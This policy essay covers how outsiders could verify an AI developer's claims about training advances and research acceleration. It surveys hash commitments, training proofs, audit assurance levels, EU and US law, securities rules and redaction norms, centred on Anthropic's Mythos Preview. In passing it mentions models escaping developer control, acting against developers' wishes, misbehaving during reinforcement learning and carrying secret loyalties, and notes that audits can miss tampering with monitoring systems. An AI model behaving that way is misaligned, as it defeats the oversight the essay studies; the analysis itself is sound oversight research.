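A developer can also promise to publish the method later. A fixed date is the simplest arrangement because everyone can see whether the developer has kept its promise. The delay need not be very long to protect most of the commercial value. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that a secret may be worth little after a year or two.

The developer could instead tie publication to an event, such as a rival publishing the same idea, after which it would have less reason to keep the method secret. Because the developer has an incentive to say that the two ideas differ, an independent expert with a sealed copy of the method could decide whether they are the same. The developer might also worry that its announcement would tell other companies which of a rival's many published ideas works. If every company keeps its methods secret, the event may never happen, so the agreement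 should include a final date.

A developer can release information in stages. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws shows only a hash and a date at first. Anthropic adds the severity and discovery date after reporting the flaw, and the name of the affected software when the disclosure period ends. For a training advance, a developer could publish a hash on the day of the discovery, the result of a supervised ablation when it releases the model, and the method and research notes 18 months later.

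Once the method is public, other researchers can test how well it works, but they can judge who discovered it only if the developer also releases the notes and AI logs. Delayed disclosure is also poorly suited to urgent safety decisions. If Anthropic misjudged its threshold in April 2026, publishing the method 18 months later would be too late to correct the mistake. Delayed disclosure could still discourage false claims, because developers would expect outsiders to check them eventually.

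### Cryptographic proofs about training

A reviewer may also want to confirm that a model came from the training run the developer describes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this problem proof-of-training-data and propose a practical set of checks:

1. Before training, the developer hashes its dataset. The hash determines the model's random starting numbers and the order in which it will see the data. Changing any of the data would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.
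2. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model, called checkpoints.
3. The developer gives the reviewer the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The reviewer tests each checkpoint on a small sample of the data. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data used immediately before it.
5. The reviewer retrains a few suspicious stretches and checks that the results are close to the developer's. They will not be identical because computer hardware introduces small random differences.

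The new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on public models with up to 1 billion. The tests detected several kinds of cheating, including a run spliced together from two others and a run with undeclared data in one segment.

A verified training record could help test whether a jump in capability came simply from more compute. The record would show the model's size and how much data it had processed. A reviewer could calculate the training compute from those figures and publish only how much compute had grown since the last model.

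The method has serious gaps. It can miss a modest amount of extra data added to a few segments, and Choi and colleagues do not claim it is secure against every attack. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the training data do not exist in advance. The checks would therefore leave out a stage where a secret advance could easily have happened.

The reviewer also has to see the data and the model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. The reviewer would hold only hashes of the files. The developer would first confirm that the cluster could not communicate with the outside world or store anything permanently.

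Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the reviewer with secrets. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved. In principle, a developer could prove every step of a training run this way, but the computation required is enormous. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if each step of the larger model took no longer to prove.

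Researchers have reduced the computation needed by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only a form of fine-tuning that changes a small number of parameters. In one setting, each step took about 17 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days. A reviewer could check the final proof on a laptop in about a fifth of a second. This method might suit a small adjustment to an existing model, but it would be far from practical for an advance in pre-training.

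Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs and leave out its training. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing its parameters. They estimate that this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates add up the times for separate operations on artificial data, because Liang and colleagues did not run a complete proof.

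The timings are for 512 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. A hard software task can involve thousands of times as many, along with outside tools that the proof does not cover. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which companies like Anthropic keep secret, so the method could not be used to hide an architectural advance. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate does not guarantee a model's provenance. It could confirm some scores that outsiders cannot measure, but it would not show why the model did well.

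### Levels of assurance

Reviewers can use most of these techniques with different levels of access, and readers need to know how much access the reviewer had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers' safety and security claims.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
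|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model, through an interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of compute use, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and detailed compute accounts, and any decision they want to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems |
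| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers and funders began investing soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but METR did not have direct access to the unreleased models.

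An auditor at AAL-1 would mostly have to accept Anthropic's word that people made the April advance. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the interviews with a sample of records, but the sample might not include the one conversation that mattered. A thorough provenance audit needs the freedom to follow any lead, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3. But auditing a single advance could be much shorter and cheaper than overseeing a whole company for years.

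The levels describe how hard it would be to mislead the auditors, not which questions the auditors ask. An AAL-4 audit could confirm every training run at a company without establishing who thought of the method, unless someone had asked the auditors to find out.

### Matching techniques to claims

None of the techniques covers a whole announcement, so a developer would need to combine several of them.

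| Technique | The model scores X | X is above the earlier trend | The cause was Y | People found Y without much help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Shows that the developer has not changed a recorded score | Shows that it did not choose the tests or revise old scores afterwards | No evidence | Rules out only models that did not yet exist |
| Supervised ablation | No evidence | No evidence | Best evidence, though uncertain at full size | No evidence |
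| Provenance audit | No evidence | No evidence | Shows when the developer adopted Y, but not its effect | Best evidence, though the delay without AI remains a judgement |
| Delayed disclosure | No evidence | No evidence | Good evidence once others have tested the method | Some evidence, if the notes and AI logs come out too |
| Proof-of-training-data | No evidence | No evidence | Can test whether extra compute is a rival explanation | No evidence |
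| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Strong evidence, but only for short tests on small models so far | Possible with a dated series of models | No evidence | No evidence |

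## What laws, agreements and company policies require

None of the main AI laws requires developers to use these techniques. European Union law comes closest to requiring disclosure of the details Anthropic withheld in April, because developers that sell models there must be ready to describe their training methods confidentially to regulators. American states mostly regulate what developers publish about catastrophic risk, while securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. A developer can comply with all these rules without establishing whether a person or an AI model thought of an advance.

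### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation for each model and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and the amount of training compute. Outsiders lacked almost exactly these facts when they tried to explain the Mythos Preview jump.

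Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what outsiders guessed for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused. Under the code, a developer normally sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must describe how the developer trained the model and how the model differs from the developer's earlier ones.

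The developer must also report anything about the model that could change the wider risk. The code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities, and new architectures that make models materially more capable or efficient. This is the closest current law comes to requiring developers to report a breakthrough. The requirement would clearly cover a new architecture behind a sudden jump in capabilities, but it might not cover a better way of choosing training data, which the developer would still have to mention in its account of the training.

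A developer may remove information from the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, not for commercial reasons. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. Under Article 78 of the Act, officials must protect trade secrets and request only what they strictly need. The AI Office could therefore read a full description of Anthropic's advance and be unable to tell anyone what it had learned. The Act has no procedure for endorsing a company's explanation, so the public might not find out that officials had looked at it.

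Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to disclose who thought of a method. A developer could truthfully explain why it chose a new method without mentioning that the idea came from an earlier model. The Commission may ask for more information, but only to check compliance or assess systemic risk. A developer that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading answers, deliberately or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

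Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, based on the figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its maximum fine in 2027 would therefore be at least $1 billion.

The timing of the reports is a weakness, however. A model report is not due until the model goes on the market, but a model that speeds up research does so as soon as the company's staff start using it. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview widely inside the company six weeks before announcing it.

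### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these developers releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) that a system card with this information meets the requirement.

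The developer also has to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish anything about the training method, data or compute.

ZwillGen, another law firm, lists the permitted grounds for redaction as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. These are good rules, but they apply only to documents that the law requires. The law doesn't require an account of training, so a developer that leaves one out doesn't have to justify the omission as a redaction.

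SB 53 is more likely to apply to an attribution claim through its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how the developer manages it. The law limits catastrophic risk to harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that come about in certain ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Faster AI research is not one of those ways, so California's attorney general would have to argue that "people made this advance" was a statement about how Anthropic manages the listed risks. That argument is reasonable, because Anthropic used the claim to decide whether its models had crossed a safety threshold, but it could fail, and no court has ruled on it.

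SB 53 also bars large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their "frontier AI framework", the safety document it requires them to publish. Anthropic's framework, introduced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company described as voluntary. The threshold for doubled progress is in that policy, so a false statement about the threshold might not break this rule.

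The bill mostly protects developers who make honest mistakes. The California Legislature's analysis of its late amendments lists an exemption for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If Anthropic sincerely relied on what its researchers told it, it would still have to have been reasonable to base the claim on interviews alone. A prosecutor might use METR's criticisms of the company's staff survey to argue that it was not.

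California receives some information about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The legislature removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A sudden rise in the pace of research would not count as a critical safety incident.

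New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But its rules on published reports are much like California's and leave the same gap on training.

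### The federal agreements

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

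Early access would help officials check a benchmark score, but not an explanation of why the model improved. Officials with this much leverage could presumably also ask about training, but outsiders don't know whether they do. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details of the framework in November.

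The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

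Auditors could examine an attribution claim well if their contracts let them read research records. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures would learn nothing about who made an advance. As of early December, the public doesn't know which kind of audit the companies will buy, or how many of the findings they will publish.

### The companies' own policies

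Anthropic's promises about secrecy are more specific than American law requires, but they concern its risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the company published the Mythos Preview system card, has sections on redacting risk reports and having outsiders review them. Anthropic explained the jump in the system card, so those promises did not clearly apply to the explanation.

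Anthropic published a risk report on the model the same day. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the same two reasons for redaction as the company's pilot report: a higher risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. Anthropic says its technical staff can see the redacted text and some external reviewers will. It also promises to ask every internal and external reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate, which is useful because it invites them to object to cuts they think are unjustified.

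That report is about the danger that the model might act against its developers' wishes, not the pace of research, but undisclosed training details matter to it too. Anthropic acknowledges that capability rose more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, and so gives less weight to the good record of its earlier models. It still takes some reassurance from that record because, it argues, the parts of development most relevant to a model's goals had not changed much. In a footnote at this point, the company says it removed some content to protect its intellectual property. If the missing text described the advance, the reviewers would have seen it while considering whether the model might act against its developers' wishes, not how fast research was moving.

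Anthropic's policy requires formal outside review only under certain conditions. When the company introduced version 3 in February, it wrote that its models had not yet met those conditions and that it was running pilots. METR's reviews came out of such voluntary arrangements, and their terms changed from one review to the next.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise less outside review than Anthropic, and neither matches its commitment to have reviewers comment on its redactions. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI commits to having third parties test a model when it thinks a release warrants this and when such testing is available and feasible. Its safety advisers may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) provides for telling government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability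 level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

OpenAI makes one promise that could apply to a case like Mythos Preview. For major releases, it says it will publish any context about a model's development that was decisive in choosing to release it. If OpenAI had relied on a discovery made by humans to conclude that a model was safe, it would have to mention the discovery, but it could redact or summarise the details to protect its intellectual property.

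All three companies have a threshold that depends on what caused a speed-up. One way a model could reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and continuing to do so for several months. Google DeepMind has a level for AI that has been used to push progress substantially above its historical rate. Neither framework sets a standard of evidence for determining the cause.

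These policies also bind a company only while it keeps them. Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in April and again in July, and its share filing shows it is considering another revision.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026. The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans leaving out a material fact if that makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

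The Supreme Court explained the limits of this rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored large amounts of high-sulphur fuel oil, and Macquarie had not told investors how a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might hurt that business. The share price fell when demand for storage fell, and an investor sued. The Court ruled unanimously that an investor suing under this part of the rule must identify a statement that the company's silence made misleading. Silence alone is not a violation, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information.

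If Alder, the imaginary developer, sells shares and tells investors nothing about how it trained Alder 4, its silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5. If Alder announces that "our researchers devised the method" but leaves out that Alder 3 proposed it, the announcement is a half-truth, and investors could sue if the difference mattered to them. In either case, Alder doesn't have to reveal the method, as long as the details it withholds wouldn't change what a reasonable investor understood from any announcement it made.

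The rules are stricter for the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or half-truth, or if it leaves out a material fact that regulations required. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. Opinions can also be misleading, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that tells investors its models have not crossed a threshold implies that it has properly checked.

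Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, made AI's role in research relevant to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that is right, how much of an advance came from AI is plainly material to investors.

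A week later, Anthropic amended the filing. Rijo quotes a new passage in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026) gives a longer version in Chinese translation, in which Anthropic bases the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. The company maintains that no current model has reached that threshold, but says it is still evaluating the underlying data. It also says it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to guarantee this.

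In the same translation, the company admits that it has previously failed to notice in time when its research sped up greatly. It doesn't say which times it means, so the admission doesn't directly contradict the April account. But that account relied partly on the assumption that staff would notice if AI were dramatically speeding up their work, and the admission makes this assumption much harder to accept.

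Anthropic's use of the word "may" in its filing carries some legal risk. In a 2023 case against Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Three days after Anthropic amended its filing, METR published its view that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic has a good defence, because it told investors that the data were still under evaluation, and METR's view was public two weeks before the shares began trading on the stock market.

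IT之家 also reports a more sceptical view that a company selling shares benefits from hinting that it will soon have self-improving models. Anthropic has reasons to emphasise AI's contribution when it addresses investors and to play it down when it applies its safety threshold. Securities law gives the company a strong reason to keep the two accounts consistent.

The filing also includes compute information that Anthropic leaves out of its system cards. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These figures show how fast the company's total compute is likely to grow, but not how much of it went into any one model.

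Anthropic states on the cover of its amended filing, *S-1/A-1*, that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

### The April passage under today's rules

These rules might cover two claims Anthropic made in April. It said that specific human discoveries produced the gains it could identify, and that earlier models had given no significant help. The consequences today would depend on whether the claims were false and, if so, whether Anthropic knew.

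| Rules | Who could obtain the hidden details | If the claims were an honest mistake | If Anthropic knew they were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office, in confidence | A fine is possible if Anthropic carelessly repeated them in reply to a formal request | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, if it repeated them in such a reply |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody as a matter of routine | No violation if the claims were reasonable | Up to $1 million, if they count as statements about catastrophic risk |
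| New York's RAISE Act, from January | Nobody as a matter of routine | Probably as in California | Similar to California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Federal framework and accord | Possibly officials or auditors | No known penalty | No known penalty |
| Anthropic's own policy | Reviewers of a risk report, if it covers the advance | A correction | Damage to its reputation |
| Securities law | Shareholders, if a court lets their lawsuit proceed | Liability only if the registration statement repeated them | Liability if they misled investors about something material |

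The EU's rules would do the most to establish what caused the jump. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, so it is debatable whether it put the model on the EU market. But it must have documentation for Fable 5, the later model for general use, wherever it sells that model in the EU. If Anthropic also used the April advance to train Fable 5, the AI Office can ask the company to describe the advance.

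Shareholders would have a weak case over the April passage itself, although Rule 10b-5 already applied to Anthropic then because it covers private share sales too. Anyone who bought shares in November could also read the company's later warnings about acceleration, so they would struggle to show that the older, more reassuring account had misled them.

These rules do the least to support checks of the claim that earlier models gave no significant help. An EU official could read a complete description of the method and still not know whether a person or a model suggested it. California would require Anthropic to keep an unredacted copy for five years if it had redacted this passage, but it redacted nothing. None of the AI laws specifically requires Anthropic to keep the notebooks and chat logs that could show where the idea came from.

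## What a developer may withhold and what it still owes

Few people argue that Anthropic should have published its training method in April. But the company told the public that its models had not crossed a danger threshold, and one of its reasons was a discovery it would not describe. A developer that uses a secret in this way owes the public some evidence, though much less than full disclosure.

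### The argument for a duty

The argument has three premises:

1. The developer uses a hidden advance to support a public conclusion about risk.
2. People exposed to the risk are entitled to evidence that they, or someone they have reason to trust, can check.
3. The developer can release part of that evidence without giving away the method.

If all three are true, the developer owes that part of the evidence.

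Anthropic relied on the advance to claim that the gains were "confidently attributable to human research", but even without the advance it might have concluded that its models were below the threshold. Its main reason for that conclusion was that staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing researchers. If the passage about the advance were deleted, readers would still have an argument that AI's average help was too small to bend the trend, but nothing on whether an earlier model had supplied a crucial idea.

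A more awkward objection is that the duty puts candid developers at a disadvantage, since a developer that gives no explanation owes no evidence. But a developer with a threshold like Anthropic's can't apply it without a view on what caused an acceleration. In the April card, Anthropic accepts that if it detects an acceleration, "further investigation is necessary" to find out whether AI is responsible. A company that publishes its verdict but withholds the investigation is relying on hidden evidence just as much, and readers should trust the verdict less.

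For most risks, the public is entitled only to test results, provided outsiders test the model thoroughly. A model harms people through what it does, so one that can't help anyone make a weapon is equally harmless whether a person or Claude devised its training. Test results aren't enough for AI-driven research acceleration, where the danger is in the process that produces the models. Anthropic writes that it cares about "the model's contribution to the pace of AI development", and no benchmark score measures that. Its automated research tasks came closest, and Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them.

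A more general doubt is whether a private company owes strangers access to its records because they are worried. In other dangerous industries the public rarely sees such records, but somebody does. Drug companies, for example, show regulators manufacturing details that their rivals never see. The premise therefore allows a trusted reader to take the public's place. Byrne argued in December that Parliament should have this role, writing that the committee "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks" facing the country. Cotra argues that a catastrophe would harm people outside the industry as much as anyone, but that they gain much less than company employees do from faster AI development, which is a reason to want them as readers.

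The usual objection to partial release is that a rival might combine small facts, such as the size and date of a gain, with job adverts, published papers and gossip, and work out the method. This is a good reason for a developer to judge its disclosures together instead of one at a time. But Anthropic had already revealed that the advance existed and that people had made it. It did not say how many people it interviewed, whether anyone compared their answers with chat logs, or whether the reviewers agreed, and no combination of those facts would help a rival train a model.

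### Grades of detail

A developer has many options between saying nothing about a training advance and publishing the full recipe. The table shows what Alder, the imaginary developer, might publish about an advance used to train Alder 4.

| Grade | What Alder might publish | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "A research advance improved Alder 4" | Search harder, knowing that there is something to find |
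| Kind | "It concerns how we choose training data" | Search in one place |
| Size | "It cut the compute we needed by between half and two-thirds" | Decide how much to spend on the search |
| Date | "We had the idea before we had Alder 3" | Very little |
| Origin | "A researcher proposed it, and Alder 2 wrote most of the test code" | Very little, unless Alder names the researcher |
| Checking | "An auditor compared our interviews with our records and agreed" | Nothing |
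| Method | A description of how Alder chooses the data | Try the same thing |
| Full recipe | The code, the settings and the data | Copy it |

Rivals mostly want to know what kind of advance it is, the method and the recipe. Outsiders mostly need the date, the origin and how the advance was checked to judge who made it, and they need its size to judge whether it explains a jump in capability. These needs overlap little, so a developer can often meet its duty to outsiders without revealing much that rivals want.

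### Reasons for secrecy

Commercial value is a real reason to keep a method secret. In October, Anthropic gave training information as an example of what is commercially sensitive. If a threefold gain lets Alder train a model for $1 billion instead of $3 billion, the method is worth up to $2 billion to a rival planning a similar model, and nobody could expect Alder to give that away. But the money goes to Alder, not to the people exposed to the risk, so this reason supports showing the evidence to a confidential reader rather than hiding it from everyone. The value also fades, as OpenAI found when DeepSeek published a method comparable to o1's within months.

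Anthropic's other reason for redacting METR's assessment was that the details could speed up other developers. This is a better reason, because the public also has an interest in avoiding that. If rivals move faster, everyone has less time to make the models safe. The reason also fits Anthropic's wider position. White points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and in early December proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

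However, secrecy slows only the companies that don't have the secret. Anthropic kept using its own advances, and by METR's estimate it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A company might use its lead to slow down when safety requires it, and this sometimes happens. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is using its lead for safety unless they know how fast it is moving and why. Similarly, a regulator could not enforce Amodei's speed limit without knowing how much of a company's progress came from AI, and Anthropic cut much of the evidence on that question from METR's report.

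Competition between states strengthens both reasons, since a leaked method could help a foreign government as well as a foreign company. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of copying their models by distillation.

A company that distils a model learns from its outputs, so it needs access to the model but doesn't need to know how it was trained. Anthropic therefore doesn't prevent distillation by withholding its training method. Withholding it may stop a rival from making the next advance on its own, which is a reason to keep the method secret but not the number of people interviewed.

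Misuse is usually the weakest reason for hiding a training advance, because few criminals have a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts. A better method might still make smaller dangerous models cheaper to train. Misuse is a much stronger reason for hiding a scaffold, which anyone with access to a good model can copy.

The next table rates how far each reason justifies keeping a detail from the public.

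| Grade | Commercial value | Not speeding up rivals | Competition between states | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Kind | Sometimes strong | Sometimes strong | Sometimes strong | Weak, except for scaffolds |
| Size | Moderate | Weak | Weak | None |
| Date | Weak | None | None | None |
| Origin | Weak | None | None | None |
| Checking | None | None | None | None |
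| Method | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak, except for scaffolds |
| Full recipe | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak, except for scaffolds |

On these ratings, a developer may withhold the method and the recipe for as long as they are valuable. If it has used the advance to reassure people, it should publish the advance's date, its origin, how it was checked, and at least its rough size. It is harder to decide whether the developer should also disclose what kind of advance it was.

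### When the kind of advance is the clue

Suppose a rival of Alder has 24 plausible research directions and can test three each quarter. It needs up to two years to find the one that works. If Alder reveals that its advance concerns the choice of training data, and only three of the 24 directions do, the rival needs just one quarter, saving up to 21 months.

Even if a rival doesn't know where to look, news that an advance exists may persuade investors to pay for six tests a quarter instead of three, which would cut the search to a year at most. Anthropic accepted this risk when it announced the advance in April.

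METR had a similar problem in November, when it found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Alder could try a broader category, such as "a change in training". It could also rule out the explanations that matter for risk without naming the true one. For example, saying "Most of the gain did not come from a larger training run" would rule out the main rival explanation and leave all 24 directions possible.

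A developer can reveal information by withholding details selectively. If Alder names the kind of advance behind every model except Alder 4, rivals will guess that Alder 4's advance is unusually easy to copy. Alder could avoid this by using the same form for every model and always leaving the kind of advance blank. A reviewer who knows what the advance was could then report whether it affects the conclusion about risk.

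In rare cases, any useful statement about a training advance might reveal the method. The developer may then stay silent about the advance, but it should not use the advance to reassure the public. It would have to base its conclusion on other evidence or admit that it can't show why it is confident.

### Publishing everything

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan centres on a deal in which the United States and China regulate the most advanced AI together.

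The plan depends on what the group calls total research transparency. As Cotra describes it, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, scaling curves and model designs, and could run the experiments that researchers can run. The finished models' weights and customers' data would stay off limits, even to the researchers. Under these rules, critics of Anthropic's April explanation could have tested the advance themselves.

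Cotra finds this very attractive. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts will matter, as METR had to when it wrote its questionnaire. Researchers at rival companies, who have some of the most relevant expertise, could object at once if a company broke the spirit of a rule. Companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into models that governments and armies later depend on.

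The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the race between companies. A company that can't keep a new method to itself has less reason to hurry to find one. Anthropic, by contrast, argues for secrecy on the assumption that rivals will race regardless and that each published method makes them faster. Which view is right probably depends on whether every company has to publish, because if only one does, the others can use its methods while keeping their own secret.

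The main drawback is that secret projects outside the deal could use the published methods. The group very roughly guesses that about 67% of progress in methods would leak to these projects. Its guess falls to about 47% if auditors worked inside a secure site and released only edited reports, and to about 14% if researchers could not leave the site. The group accepts the leaks because it worries more about governments making bad rules with poor information, and it would reduce the leaks by slowing the search for new methods.

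Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The proposal is a reason to negotiate a transparency deal, but it does not show that Anthropic owed anyone its training recipe in April, when no deal required its rivals to publish theirs in return.

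### Auditors and the conflict of interest

Cotra thinks outside auditing is the likely substitute, and describes METR's job as building a prototype of it. Anthropic broadly wants the same thing. In its October announcement, it set out to close the gap between how well evaluators understand a company's systems and how well the company does. It also wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

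An auditor bound by confidentiality can also read about an advance in the week it happens, while the public may have to wait until the method has lost its value. Brinsa argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight will happen between an internal advance and its publication, if it happens at all.

But the need for confidentiality leaves open who should decide what stays secret. METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its autumn assessment, but Anthropic controlled what readers could see of the evidence. Anthropic judged whether secrecy was necessary while also benefiting from it. This is a problem even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because people who have spent years protecting a secret will tend to overestimate how much a stranger could learn from a small piece of it.

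Byrne thought Anthropic's refusal to share the uncut report added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. One refusal is weak evidence for that, because slowing rivals may serve safety as well as commercial interests. But Anthropic can't resolve the doubt by repeating its own judgement.

METR has not settled the question either. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the November redactions without endorsing it. METR also made no judgement about the omissions from the February risk report. It set a better precedent in March, when it read an unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and included a summary of the redactions in its review (METR, 2026).

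A reviewer could also rule on each cut and publish only whether it was justified. The developer could help by giving a reason for each one. Byrne's committee asked for roughly this in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the committee wanted either the full text or an explanation of each redaction. White's reply gave the same two reasons for all of them. Labels such as "commercial" or "would speed up rivals" would have put little burden on Anthropic and let the committee concentrate on the purely commercial cuts, where the case for showing it the text is strongest.

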